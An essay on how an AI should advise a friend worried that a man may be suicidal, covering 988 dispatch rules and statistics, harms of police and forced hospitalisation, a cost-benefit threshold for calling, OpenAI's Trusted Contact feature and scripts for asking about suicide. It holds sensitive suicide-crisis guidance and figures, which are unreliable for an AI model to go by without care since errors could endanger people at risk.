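Suppose Dan's sister doesn't pick up and his neighbour is away. Maya could call an ambulance or the police now, before anyone has seen him. If he has taken an overdose, those twenty minutes could decide whether he lives. If he has just gone to bed angry, police or paramedics will wake him, perhaps by breaking his door, and may take him to hospital against his will. Maya can't ask for his consent because he isn't answering. Crisis lines face this choice every day, so their rules are a good place to start.

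### What the 988 Lifeline requires

Under the 988 guide for counsellors, a person is at imminent risk when staff believe the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future" unless someone acts. According to 988 Lifeline, counsellors may conclude this when the person states, or a third party reports, both a desire and an intent to die, and the person is capable of acting on it. Maya can't report any of that yet. "Done" might express a wish to die, but a counsellor would need to know more.

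Even when someone is at imminent risk, counsellors must start with the least invasive action that could keep the person safe, which means working with them and respecting their wishes where possible. Under the 988 Lifeline safety policy, which was due for review in May 2026, counsellors must send emergency services without consent if the person still can't or won't act to stay safe, or has already begun an attempt, and may not do so otherwise. When a friend calls, the centre's rules must also tell staff to try to reach the person at risk directly. A supervisor reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. The guide tells supervisors to check whether the counsellor asked about a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which someone with a mental illness sets out the treatment they would want in a crisis.

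An AI can advise Maya to try things in the same order, but it has no supervisor to consult, and nobody will review its advice the next morning.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) gives the fullest figures on how often counsellors send help. Counsellors sent emergency services on 2.0% of nearly two million calls between 2019 and 2023, and on 0.8% of all calls they did so without the person's consent. The rates were much higher among calls where counsellors saw an imminent risk. KFF reports that 988 now gets more than 600,000 contacts a month. If 2% of calls, texts and chats still lead to a dispatch, that is about 12,000 dispatches a month.

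| Calls with imminent risk | Number | Sent with consent | Sent without consent | Sent, person not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls in general, 2019–2023 | 66,209 | 25.3% | 24.8% | 8.4% |
| Calls about someone else, October 2020 to September 2021 | 2,407 | 13.9% | 20.5% | 4.8% |
| Calls about someone else, April to September 2021 | 4,649 | 16.0% | 28.3% | 3.9% |

When the caller is a friend or relative, counsellors send emergency services without the consent of the person in crisis more often than with it, presumably because they often have no chance to ask. In the last two rows, emergency services were sent on 39% and 48% of calls, somewhat below the 58.1% in the study by Gould and colleagues.

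These figures are rough because centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some dispatches may belong to calls that nobody had classed as imminent risk. Practice also varies widely between centres. In 2007 data from four centres, the dispatch rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% for all calls and from zero to 20.1% for calls about someone else. Whether police come to Dan's door could therefore depend on which centre answers the call. Drapeau thinks the definition of imminent risk partly explains the variation, and cites a psychiatrist's remark that the word "imminent" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists".

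### The case against sending police

*The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) calls for hotlines to stop intervening without consent altogether. It draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. Some described police violence, forced medication, and physical or sexual assault after a hotline sent responders. Others lost jobs or became more suicidal. Such a sample can't show how common these harms are. Trans Lifeline, a hotline that opposes intervening without consent, helped fund the work.

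Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, describes S., a Black veteran who rang the crisis line during his lunch break because he was "feeling pretty down". Police came to the aircraft hangar where he worked, took his access badge and led him to an ambulance in front of his colleagues. The ambulance cost him $1,050. H., a law student, spent about two weeks in hospital after a call and was billed $50,000, which she negotiated down to $20,000. Both say they weren't about to kill themselves.

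Police can also kill the person they came to help. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* covers 10,615 US shootings between 2015 and 2020 in which police injured or killed someone. In 23% of them, the person showed signs of a mental health or substance problem. Most of these people had threatened others, but 10% had shown only signs of self-harm. That is about 245 people in six years, so the risk on any one call must be low. A clinician was present at 1% of these encounters. According to *Specialized Mental Health Crisis Response Activities Within US Law Enforcement Agencies*, people who show signs of mental illness are over seven times as likely as others to die in a police shooting, though they also meet the police more often.

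A forced hospital stay may do harm too. Liberty Street Economics (2025), a New York Fed blog, describes a study of involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The researchers compared patients who happened to get a doctor inclined to hospitalise with similar patients who got a more reluctant one. The results apply only to patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would not. For these patients, hospitalisation raised the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%, according to the researchers' *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization*.

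deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the hospitalised patients may have been sicker to begin with, and that deaths were too rare to support the conclusion. The first objection works only if sicker patients tended to get the stricter doctors, which is what the design tries to rule out. The second is harder to dismiss. But the finding fits with research that Coleman (2024), in *Holding the Guardrails on Involuntary Commitment*, cites, in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide after they left.

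Fear of these outcomes also keeps people from asking for help. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of American adults worried that using 988 would bring the police. Some of the people Leigh and colleagues interviewed held back during calls or stopped calling. Similarly, if Maya's call brings police tonight and Dan didn't need them, he may not text her the next time he needs help.

Leigh and colleagues argue that these risks from police and hospitals are greatest for Black, disabled, LGBTQ+ and poor people. They also complain of secrecy. The federal agency responsible for 988 took two years to answer their request for records and sent nothing about emergency interventions.

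Finally, they cite research in which professionals predicted suicide little better than chance, which would mean that many unwanted visits go to people who would not have killed themselves. Much of that research followed people for years, so it doesn't show how well anyone can judge the risk on a single night. But Drapeau knows of no study that has tested whether 988's criteria predict suicide in the short term.

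### The case for calling anyway

988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) concedes that the value of a police response for suicide prevention is questionable. It says counsellors must learn that police are armed, that they discriminate, and that a forced intervention can cause trauma, shame and debt. It still defends intervening as a last resort. It argues that most suicidal people are torn about dying until the end, that distress can stop them seeing any other way out of their pain, and that alcohol, drugs or psychosis may impair their judgement further.

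It adds that someone who rings a suicide prevention line is probably torn about dying. That argument is weaker for Dan because he texted a friend instead, though the text may have been his way of asking for help.

Drapeau notes that researchers who listened in on crisis calls in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services to six and took no rescue action in ten. The line wrote its guidelines on imminent risk in response. A complete ban on intervening without consent could bring that problem back. Drapeau told CBS News, in *Will 988 call the police*, that somebody has to respond when a caller has already injured themselves.

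988's encouraging overall results provide very little evidence about whether sending help without consent saves lives, because counsellors do this on fewer than 1% of calls. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports a study in which, between July 2022 and December 2024, suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% below the earlier trend, with larger falls in the ten states that took up 988 most.

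The critics are most persuasive about people who are awake, talking and not yet hurt. A man who has swallowed pills or can't be woken needs an ambulance, and waiting for his consent could kill him, so the critics are least persuasive in that case. Dan could be in either position, which makes it hard to decide whether to call.

### Mobile crisis teams and other countries

Sending a mobile crisis team instead of police avoids part of the dilemma. NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025) reports that about 2,000 US teams saw 890,753 people in 2024. In the typical state, teams resolved 67% of visits without more intensive care. On average, 15% of visits ended in an emergency room and 4.8% involved police or an arrest, though the latter share was 29% in one state.

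Those are good numbers, but the states decide what counts as resolved, and there was no comparison group. Dispatchers also tend to send police to the calls that sound most dangerous, so the teams probably get the easier ones. Mad in America points out that police often come with the teams, and that the teams can also have someone hospitalised by force. Maya should ask who would come and how soon.

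Her options depend on where Dan lives. *Who you gonna call* reports that Australian law requires police to answer mental health calls around the clock, and that they mostly go without a clinician. The director of British Columbia's crisis centre told Mad in America that it sends police on about 2% of calls, a rate similar to 988's. In England, the NHS's 111 number has a mental health option, ambulances don't bill patients and most police don't carry guns, so a mistaken call there is likely to do Dan less harm than it would in the United States. An AI should find out which country he is in before it weighs whether she should call.

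### A threshold for calling

The trade-off can be put as a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that Dan is in danger. Let *B* be the harm that a call averts if he is, and *H* the harm that the call does him either way, through fright, a broken lock, a bill or a small chance of injury. On average, calling does more good than harm when

*pB* − *H* > 0, or *p* > *H* / *B*.

If *B* is 50 and *H* is 1, Maya should call when the danger is above 2%. If *H* is 5, the threshold rises to 10%. The danger estimates from the previous section are 17% if Dan's exact text is worrying and 5% if the AI has only Maya's summary. At 17%, she should call either way. At 5%, she should call if *H* is 1 and hold off if *H* is 5. Pasting Dan's exact text into the chat takes a few seconds and could change the decision.

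These numbers are less certain than they look. *B* is smaller than the value of Dan's life, because he might survive without a call or die despite one. If a death counts as 100, *B* is 50 only if the call lowers his chance of dying by 50 percentage points. If the call lowers it by 20 points, *B* is 20, the thresholds become 5% and 25%, and even 17% isn't always enough to justify calling.

*H* is just as uncertain. The Allegheny County study found one extra percentage point of risk of death, which adds 1 to *H* on the same scale. If a call were certain to put Dan in hospital against his will, and the finding applied to him, the lower threshold would double from 2% to 4%.

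*H* is also higher for someone whom police are more likely to hurt. Applying the formula literally would make the AI wait longer before getting help for a Black man, or for a deaf man who might not hear an order, and that delay would be a second injustice. It would be better to make the call less dangerous. The AI can ask Maya whether anything would make a police visit especially risky for Dan, and suggest she ask for an ambulance or a crisis team. She should tell the dispatcher about his deafness and whether she knows of any weapon. The dispatcher still decides who goes, and she mustn't leave out a weapon to keep the police away.

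Another problem is scale. If an AI advised a call whenever the chance of danger reached 2%, 49 of every 50 calls made at that threshold would be about people in no danger. One such call may be reasonable, but thousands a night could delay ambulances for other people, and neither Maya nor Dan would see those delays.

### Checking first, with a deadline

The formula also covers only two options for Maya, calling or doing nothing. Suppose the neighbour comes home and can look in on Dan within ten minutes to find out for certain whether he is in danger. The check harms Dan by 0.2 on the same scale. If he is in danger, the delay reduces the benefit of calling from 50 to 45. The table compares the average gain from calling now with the gain from checking first and calling only if he is in danger.

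| Chance of danger | Harm from the call | Call now | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 17% | 5 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 5 | −2.5 | 1.8 |

Checking first is the best option in three of the four cases and nearly as good in the other. It does best when a call would do a lot of harm, because it spares Dan the police if he is only asleep. But a real check can mislead, since he might shout "I'm fine" through the door after taking pills. The harm from the delay could also be much greater than 5. At 17%, and when a call would do little harm, checking first is already worse once the harm from the delay exceeds about 4.

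Without a deadline, a check can become an excuse for waiting. The AI could tell Maya, "If nobody has seen him or spoken to him by 11.15, call an ambulance." An unanswered knock also makes it more likely that he is in danger, since a man who is only sulking would often tell the neighbour to go away. If he says he has taken something, has a weapon in his hand, is standing somewhere he could jump from, or doesn't respond when someone can see him, whoever learns of it should call at once instead of spending ten minutes checking, and should stay out of reach of any weapon.

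An AI that can make phone calls shouldn't call emergency services about Dan on its own. The dispatcher would get a third-hand account and couldn't question Maya, who knows him. The AI should instead connect Maya to the dispatcher so she can speak to them herself.

### Consent given in advance

Dan could have settled part of this on a better day. With OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company announced on May 7 that adult users could name one other adult for ChatGPT to alert if they seem to be at risk. It works as follows:

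1. *Enrolment.* Dan names Maya in his settings. She gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept.
2. *Detection.* Automated systems look for signs that he is talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious concern. If they find any, ChatGPT tells him that it may notify Maya, and encourages him to contact her himself.
3. *Human review.* A small trained team looks at the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
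4. *The notice.* If the reviewers are worried, Maya gets a short message saying that suicide came up and asking her to check in. It includes general tips on how to help, but nothing that Dan wrote.

Either of them can end the arrangement at any time. It is closer to what Leigh and colleagues want from hotlines than 988's practice is, because Dan has agreed to it beforehand and gets a warning before anyone reads his conversation. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if he doesn't get that warning, no reviewer sees the conversation and Maya isn't notified.

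However, he has agreed only to let a friend hear about it, not to let police come. Maya would also learn less from the notice than she has from his text, because the notice wouldn't include his words or any hint of a method or plan. An hour is too long to wait if he has already taken pills, and OpenAI says this isn't an emergency service.

Few people may know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about it. When a colleague opened a new account and asked the voice version directly, it said she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when a user seems suicidal in a text chat. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would prefer to offer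 it to everyone before an emergency. That seems right, because someone in a crisis would find it hard to find a menu, pick a friend and wait up to a week for an answer. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist, adds that many suicidal people believe they are a burden, which would make them reluctant to name anybody.

OpenAI reports "good adoption" but gave NPR no numbers, and there seem to be no public figures on how many notices it has sent or how many were false alarms. The nearest evidence is on the related alerts for parents of teenagers. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a test by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families. OpenAI disputes the findings. Some of the prompts may not have called for an alert, so the count doesn't give a miss rate, and the adult system may work differently. Still,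 the test is a reason for Maya, if she is Dan's trusted contact, not to assume he is safe because she has heard nothing.

### What to share about Dan, and what to keep

Maya could decline to be a trusted contact, and OpenAI would tell her what it stores about her, but Dan has no such choice when she pastes his texts into a chat. Saving his life is a good enough reason to share some of them, but only what helps someone act tonight, which depends on who that person is.

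| Who | What they need | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | His last few messages, when he last replied, any earlier attempt, who is nearby | Surname, address, photographs, older messages |
| The neighbour | That Maya can't reach him, is worried, and needs someone to knock now | His texts and his history |
| His sister | That Maya fears for his safety, and why tonight | Secrets that don't affect his safety |
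| The dispatcher | His name and address, his exact words, any pills or weapons, any disability | Maya's guess at a diagnosis |
| His employer | Nothing | All of it |

The AI should follow the same division when it drafts messages for her. If she asks for a text to his sister, it shouldn't include everything it knows. The 988 Lifeline warns that a police visit can out a young person to their parents or endanger someone with a violent partner, and a careless message to the family could do the same. But a message can also be too discreet to convey urgency. "Could you check on Dan sometime?" protects his privacy, but his sister may not act in time to save his life. "I'm worried about Dan's safety. Can you ring him right now?" reveals little more and is much harder to ignore.

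The AI needs to remember the details for the rest of the night, because Maya may write again from Dan's hallway. After that, it has little reason to keep them. It should leave his name and texts out of its long-term memory, and if the service lets her delete the conversation, it could tell her so once he is safe. If she later asks for help with a birthday message to Dan, it shouldn't bring up the crisis unless she does.

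## Guiding the conversation step by step

Maya asked what to say to Dan, but the AI has two things to deal with first. If it answers her question right away, she'll leave knowing what to say before anyone has checked on him.

### Three messages before she leaves

The first message has to be short enough for the helper to read while she looks for her keys. "Ring Dan now. If he doesn't pick up, paste his last few messages here exactly as he wrote them, and tell me when he last replied and who could get to his door before you. If you already know he has hurt himself or taken something, call an ambulance instead." The call comes before the questions because it takes seconds and might settle the matter, in which case she won't need to answer them. The last sentence is for a helper who should call an ambulance rather than keep typing.

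Suppose Dan doesn't pick up. Maya pastes his text: "I'm done. Thanks for putting up with me." He sent it at 10.20, he usually replies within minutes, and he lives alone. She has phone numbers for his sister and the neighbour across the hall.

The AI could now write, "I can't tell what he means, but that message followed by silence is reason enough for someone to see him tonight. Ring the neighbour and say, 'I can't reach Dan and I'm worried about his safety. Can you knock right now?' Then ask his sister to ring a crisis line and keep trying his phone while you drive. If nobody has seen or spoken to him by 11.15, she should call an ambulance. If you can't reach either of them, call one yourself before you leave."

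The neighbour comes first because he is two minutes from Dan and Maya is twenty minutes away. Maya gets the exact words for that call because a frightened person easily makes an urgent request sound optional. The sister gets the deadline because Maya will be driving at 11.15 and shouldn't be reading messages at the wheel.

Once both have agreed, the AI can prepare her to talk to Dan. It might say, "Has Dan ever been violent, or could he have a weapon? If so, tell me before you go. If not, start with 'Your message scared me, so I came', and let him talk. Then ask, 'Are you thinking about killing yourself?' If he says yes, ask if he means tonight and if he has already done anything. If he has, or you feel unsafe, stop talking and call an ambulance. If he hasn't, stay with him and ring a crisis line together. What will you do if he doesn't open the door?"

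That gives her one opening sentence, one question she must ask and one sign that the talking is over. She can say the rest in her own way. The final question has her repeat part of the plan. After she answers, the AI should tell her to put the phone away and go. All this takes perhaps five minutes, but the neighbour is already knocking for most of that time.

### What OpenAI tells trusted contacts to say

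OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* is guidance for people who get a notice that a friend may have discussed suicide with ChatGPT. It draws on advice from unnamed outside experts and gives sample sentences for each step.

| Step | One of OpenAI's examples | How it suits Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Open gently | "I care about you, and I wanted to check in." | Too vague for a midnight visit; she should mention the text |
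| Listen | "What has been the hardest part lately?" | Good as it is |
| Ask about suicide | "Are you having thoughts about ending your life?" | Good as it is |
| Ask about timing | "Are you thinking about doing something to hurt yourself today or sometime soon?" | She also needs to ask if he has already done something |
| Offer help | "Would it help if we called or texted a crisis line together?" | Good, if she has the number ready |
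| Agree on the next contact | "Can I check in later today or tomorrow?" | Only once it's clear he can be alone tonight |

Maya has Dan's own words, so she doesn't need the vague opening, which makes sense for someone who has received only a vague notice. Mental Health First Aid International's *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviours* (2021) recommends telling the person what they did that caused concern. Mentioning Dan's words would also honestly explain why she turned up uninvited.

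Another of OpenAI's example questions is whether the person has been thinking about "hurting yourself". Some people injure themselves without wanting to die, so if Dan said yes, Maya wouldn't know whether he meant suicide. He could also truthfully say no while planning his death. The guidelines by Kelly and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the words "suicide" and "killing yourself".

"You're not going to do anything stupid, are you?" is worse, because he can hear which answer she wants. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier research showing that the way doctors word a question biases the patient's answer, and a scared friend is probably at least as likely as a doctor to ask for reassurance.

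Choosing when to ask about suicide is harder. Nurses interviewed for *Creating a Safety Net*, a study of suicide risk assessments by telephone, feared that patients would stop talking if asked too abruptly, so they began by talking about life in general. The conversation sometimes drifted, though, and they had to bring it back to suicide. Some patients got angry at the direct question and others were relieved. A helpline worker quoted in *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* says "It sounds like you're really struggling" before asking. Maya could do the same after Dan has talked for a few minutes.

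OpenAI advises against playing the problem down, judging the person or making them feel guilty. In *Understanding ambivalence in help-seeking for suicidal people*, for example, one participant remembered lying in a heap outside the house while two sisters and a brother looked on and laughed. But the 2025 survey of support from friends and family suggests that one clumsy sentence is unlikely to ruin the visit. If Maya blurts out "How could you do this to me?", she can say sorry and carry on.

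The guidance is weaker on how to respond to the answers. It tells contacts to call emergency services if the person has a plan, whereas 988 counsellors have to try less invasive steps first. If Dan has a plan but is sitting at the kitchen table and willing to talk to a crisis line, calling the line first is better. Kelly and colleagues found that people who had been suicidal were much less in favour of sending someone straight to professional help than professionals and carers were, and some of them described crisis care in hospital as punitive. So Maya should present the hospital as a way to get help, and she should never threaten Dan with it.

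OpenAI also tells contacts to respect a person's refusal to talk if they believe the person can stay safe for now. Untrained friends are worst at making that judgement. Maya can ring the crisis line herself, from the next room if need be, and decide with someone who makes such judgements every night.

### Whether asking can plant the idea

Many helpers avoid asking about suicide because they fear it will make things worse. In *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks* (Owens, Owen and colleagues, 2011), a man whose partner later died said he had been terrified of tipping her over the edge with the wrong words. OpenAI says research shows that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Guidelines for helping Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, described in *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines*, go further, stating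 that asking "cannot put the idea in their head".

The best-known test is *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), a trial with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Researchers randomly gave some classes a survey with questions about suicide and other classes a survey without them. Two days later, 4.7% of the first group and 3.9% of the second reported suicidal thoughts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who had attempted suicide before seemed less suicidal if their survey had included questions about suicide.

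Reviews have found similar results. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, looked at 13 papers and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any of them. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies with comparison groups and found no significant effect on distress, self-injury or suicidal behaviour. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, which covers 18 studies, reports a small fall in suicidal thoughts, of 0.13 standard deviations. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, since at least some of the data compare the same people before and after.

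The averages hide some variation. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people who had answered questions on their phones for months after leaving a psychiatric ward. The table compares their experience with the school trial and two studies from the Dazzi review.

| People asked | Who or what asked | What happened |
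|---|---|---|
| 2,342 high school students (*Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*) | A survey | No detectable effect two days later |
| 63 women with borderline personality disorder and past attempts (Dazzi and colleagues) | Researchers, every four months | Suicidal feelings rose in 16.4% of 764 sessions and fell in 17.5% |
| 63 people with a history of self-harm or suicidality (Dazzi and colleagues) | Research interviewers | 57% felt better afterwards and 22% felt worse |
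| 16 people recently out of a psychiatric ward (Spangenberg and colleagues) | An app, up to four times a day | Some said the prompts set off or intensified suicidal thoughts; none said they led to suicidal actions |

In the studies in that table, none of the people asking the questions were friends of the participants. Researchers asked them, or participants answered on a form or phone with nobody asking. The participants had agreed to take part, and most weren't in acute crisis at the time.

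Failing to find an increase also doesn't show that there isn't one. In the school trial, a rough calculation puts the true effect of the questions between 0.8 percentage points fewer students with suicidal thoughts and 2.4 points more. The range would be wider if the calculation accounted for students being grouped in classes. O'Halloran (2013), in *Is this a non-inferiority trial?*, makes a similar complaint about a trial with depressed patients in general practice. The researchers designed that trial to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who felt life wasn't worth living, so they could have missed a smaller rise that would still be bad.

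Dazzi and colleagues also draw more from some of the papers they reviewed than those papers support. Several tested much more than asking about suicide, such as follow-up calls after a suicide attempt or a whole school programme. They also describe the school trial as showing less distress among students asked about suicide, but the trial found no overall difference and a benefit only among depressed students.

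One result seems to point the other way. In *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use*, people who disclosed suicidal thoughts online had more of them later. But people who are getting worse may be more likely to post, and posting online is very different from answering a friend in person.

So does any of this cover Maya? Mostly, I'd say on the evidence, the fear of planting the idea is misplaced.

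If Dan was thinking of suicide when he wrote that text, he had the idea before she rang the bell, and if he wasn't, a plain question from a worried friend is unlikely to give it to him. But a friend may react worse to his answer than a researcher would. She might gasp, cry or start arguing, and no trial has measured how that affects someone who has just said yes.

Other people wanted to be asked. A young woman in *A qualitative exploration of young people's experiences of attempted suicide* said she would have been honest if people had sat her down and asked how she was, "but nobody asked". The AI should tell Maya to ask, and explain accurately that studies haven't found that the question makes people suicidal. Few studies have looked at friends, but Maya doesn't need that detail tonight.

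### Putting distance between Dan and the means

If Dan says yes, Maya should ask whether he has thought about how he would do it, and whether what he would use is within reach. If it is, the next step is to put distance between him and it. Someone can take it away or lock it up, or Dan can spend the night somewhere else.

OpenAI's guidance leaves this out, which is its most serious gap. Its closest suggestion is to ask what could help the person feel safe.

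The case for putting distance between a person and lethal means rests on how suicidal crises usually go. The most dangerous period is often short, and many survivors report that less than an hour passed between deciding and acting. People tend to have one particular method in mind and don't readily switch to another. Roughly nine in ten people who survive an attempt don't go on to die by suicide, so someone who gets through one night may live for decades. Where governments have made a common and very lethal means harder to get, deaths from it have fallen, and total suicides have often fallen too.

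The evidence for restricting access to lethal means is some of the best in suicide prevention, but it concerns whole populations. Nobody has run a trial of friends removing dangerous items from someone's home during a crisis. Advising families does seem to lead many of them to store such items more safely, though the studies are generally too small to show whether fewer people die. It isn't clear from the mental health first aid guidelines what a layperson should do in this situation.

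Maya should therefore get Dan's agreement before she takes anything away, where she can. Asking "Can I take that home with me tonight?" gives him a say, and people who are torn about dying are sometimes relieved to hand things over. She shouldn't search his flat behind his back or try to pull anything out of his hands. If he is holding something dangerous, she should get out and call for help. If she doesn't know how to handle the item safely, it's easier to move Dan instead, and he could sleep on his sister's sofa.

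She also needs to think about the next morning, when he may feel better and ask for it back. She can agree with him now that his sister will keep it until he has talked to a professional. The AI can explain this without comparing how dangerous different means are, in case a user is really asking about themselves.

### If Dan says no

Dan might open the door, look embarrassed and say, "God, no. I was drunk and fed up." This may well be true.

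A no is weaker evidence of safety than Maya would like, though. Mad in America's *Meta-Analysis Finds Asking About Suicidal Thoughts Does Not Predict Suicide* describes a review of 70 studies, led by Catherine McHugh, that found a weak link between reporting suicidal thoughts and later dying by suicide. Owens's team interviewed 31 relatives, friends and colleagues of 14 young people who had killed themselves, and heard about many reassurances like "I'm OK, mum". One man's partner had repeatedly talked of suicide but promised she wouldn't do it, and he felt that loving her meant believing her.

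The researchers only looked at cases that ended in suicide, so their interviews can't show how often a reassurance is false. Many people who say they're fine are telling the truth. The interviews are a reason to ask Dan a little more without assuming he's lying.

Devon County Council's *It's OK to talk about suicide* suggests asking people twice how they are, since the second answer may be more honest. Maya could say, "OK. You thanked me for putting up with you and then went quiet, so I had to ask. What did you mean?" If he tells her he lost his job that afternoon, she can stay for a cup of tea and see whether his mood fits the story. If he just repeats that he's fine and wants her to leave, she has learned much less, but asking a fourth and fifth time would turn the visit into an interrogation. She'd do better to agree a time to speak tomorrow, make sure his sister knows how it went, and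 ring the crisis line for a second opinion if she's still uneasy.

### If he asks her to keep it secret

He might also say, "Yes. But you can't tell anyone." Maya should decide before she arrives that she won't promise this, because it's very hard to refuse on the spot. One man promised his suicidal partner he wouldn't talk to her mother, and he kept his word. "I had an awful lot to lose and I ended up losing it anyway," he told Owens and colleagues.

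Mental Health First Aid Australia (2025) advises helpers not to keep a suicide plan secret, but to involve the person in deciding who will be told. Instead of promising secrecy, Maya can say, "I can't keep this to myself, but you can choose who we ring first." She can promise to keep the rest private, such as the debt or the break-up that led to the plan. One friend in the interviews had kept quiet partly because the man might have lost his job if the friend spoke up. It would have helped the friend to see that telling somebody didn't have to mean telling the man's boss.

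In this case, she should also admit early on that his sister and his neighbour already know she's worried. If he finds out later that she let him believe nobody knew, he'll have a good reason not to confide in her again.

Dan may be angry anyway. A helper quoted in *Caring for a friend or family member who has experienced suicidal behaviour* told a suicidal peer's family how bad things were. The helper was met with anger and a sense of betrayal, but still thought telling them had been necessary. Some people mainly fear being forced to stay in hospital. Maya can truthfully tell Dan that most calls to crisis lines end without anyone being sent, but she can't promise that nobody will come.

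### If he doesn't open the door

Maya should knock, call his name, ring his phone and listen for it inside, and find out what the neighbour saw or heard. If there's no sign of him and the deadline has passed, she should check that his sister has called the ambulance, call it herself if not, and wait where the crew can find her.

Dan may be asleep, out, or at his sister's, but these are guesses until somebody has found him. One call to his sister can settle whether he is there. Silence like this is easy to explain away. One mother who couldn't reach her son told herself he had probably gone off to Lanzarote again. OpenAI's guidance sensibly suggests trying another way to reach the person and asking someone else to check on them, but it sets no time limit.

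It's trickier if he answers but won't open the door. If he says "I'm fine, go home," Maya knows little more than that he is alive and can speak. She could say, "I'll go, but I need to see you first," and ask him to open the door for a moment. If he refuses, she may be the wrong person for him to talk to. Mental Health First Aid International recommends helping someone who doesn't want to talk to find another person to talk to, so she can put his sister on the phone. The checklist in *Effects of the Mental Health First Aid for the suicidal person course* counts getting someone else to speak to the person as contrary to good practice, which seems right if the helper is avoiding the conversation but not if she has tried and failed. If he won't speak to anyone or show himself, she should ring the crisis line from the hallway. If he says he has taken something, or his speech starts to slur, she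 needs an ambulance.

### Whether AI improves what helpers say

The best-known trial dates from 2023 and used AI that is now several generations old. Ashish Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 people who gave peer support on TalkLife, an online mental health community. All of them replied to posts from people in distress, and a randomly chosen half had an AI that suggested phrases to add or change. The replies written with AI scored 19.6% higher on an automated measure of empathy. The gain was 38.9% among supporters who said they found this kind of writing difficult.

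That seems encouraging for Maya, who finds it difficult too, but the supporters wrote in a test setting, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone in distress felt better. A higher empathy score means the reply looks more like what raters consider empathic. The supporters could also take their time over a sentence before sending it, which nobody can do face to face.

Practice with a simulated person is closer to what she needs. In a 2025 trial, Ryan Louie and colleagues had 94 novice counsellors practise on an AI playing a client. Half also got AI feedback with suggested alternatives. That group improved by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations at asking questions and reflecting back what the client had said. The group that only practised didn't improve, and its use of empathy got worse by 0.52 standard deviations. Practising without feedback may have reinforced their bad habits, such as jumping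 to solutions.

Neither trial involved a friend on the way to a suicidal man or measured what happened to a person at risk, but they do suggest how a very short rehearsal should work. If Maya's first sentence is "Why would you send me something like that?", the AI should offer "Your message scared me" instead. Having her chat with a pretend Dan would take ten minutes and might not help.

### Keeping the phone in her pocket

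If Maya and Dan are still texting, an AI can help her with a reply, provided she keeps it short and in her own voice. Dan knows how she writes, and if she sent three polished paragraphs about holding space for his feelings, he would realize that someone else had helped write them.

The helper should keep her phone in her pocket while she is in his flat. He has just told her something he may never have told anyone, and if she starts typing, he'll wonder who she is telling. The AI's answer would also arrive a few sentences too late. No study has compared helpers who read along with helpers who prepare first, so this is a judgement, but one example of preparing is encouraging. For *Development and evaluation of a leaflet for concerned family members and friends*, Owens and Charles interviewed an emergency service worker who had read a short leaflet before talking to a depressed colleague. She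 asked him outright whether he was suicidal, and he told her he had had suicidal thoughts. She thought she had discussed it far more openly than she would have without the leaflet.

Maya can write the question and the crisis line's number on a scrap of paper before she leaves. If she needs to use her phone, she should tell Dan why: "I'm going to find that number so we can ring them together." She shouldn't have an AI listening through an earpiece or on speaker, because Dan hasn't agreed to that and would be right to object. But if Dan is unconscious, she should put the phone on speaker on the floor beside him, with the emergency dispatcher on the line.

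If she steps into the hallway at half past midnight and writes to the AI again, she'll have a minute at most. The AI should ask who is with Dan right now and whether he has hurt himself, and then answer the one thing she came out to ask.
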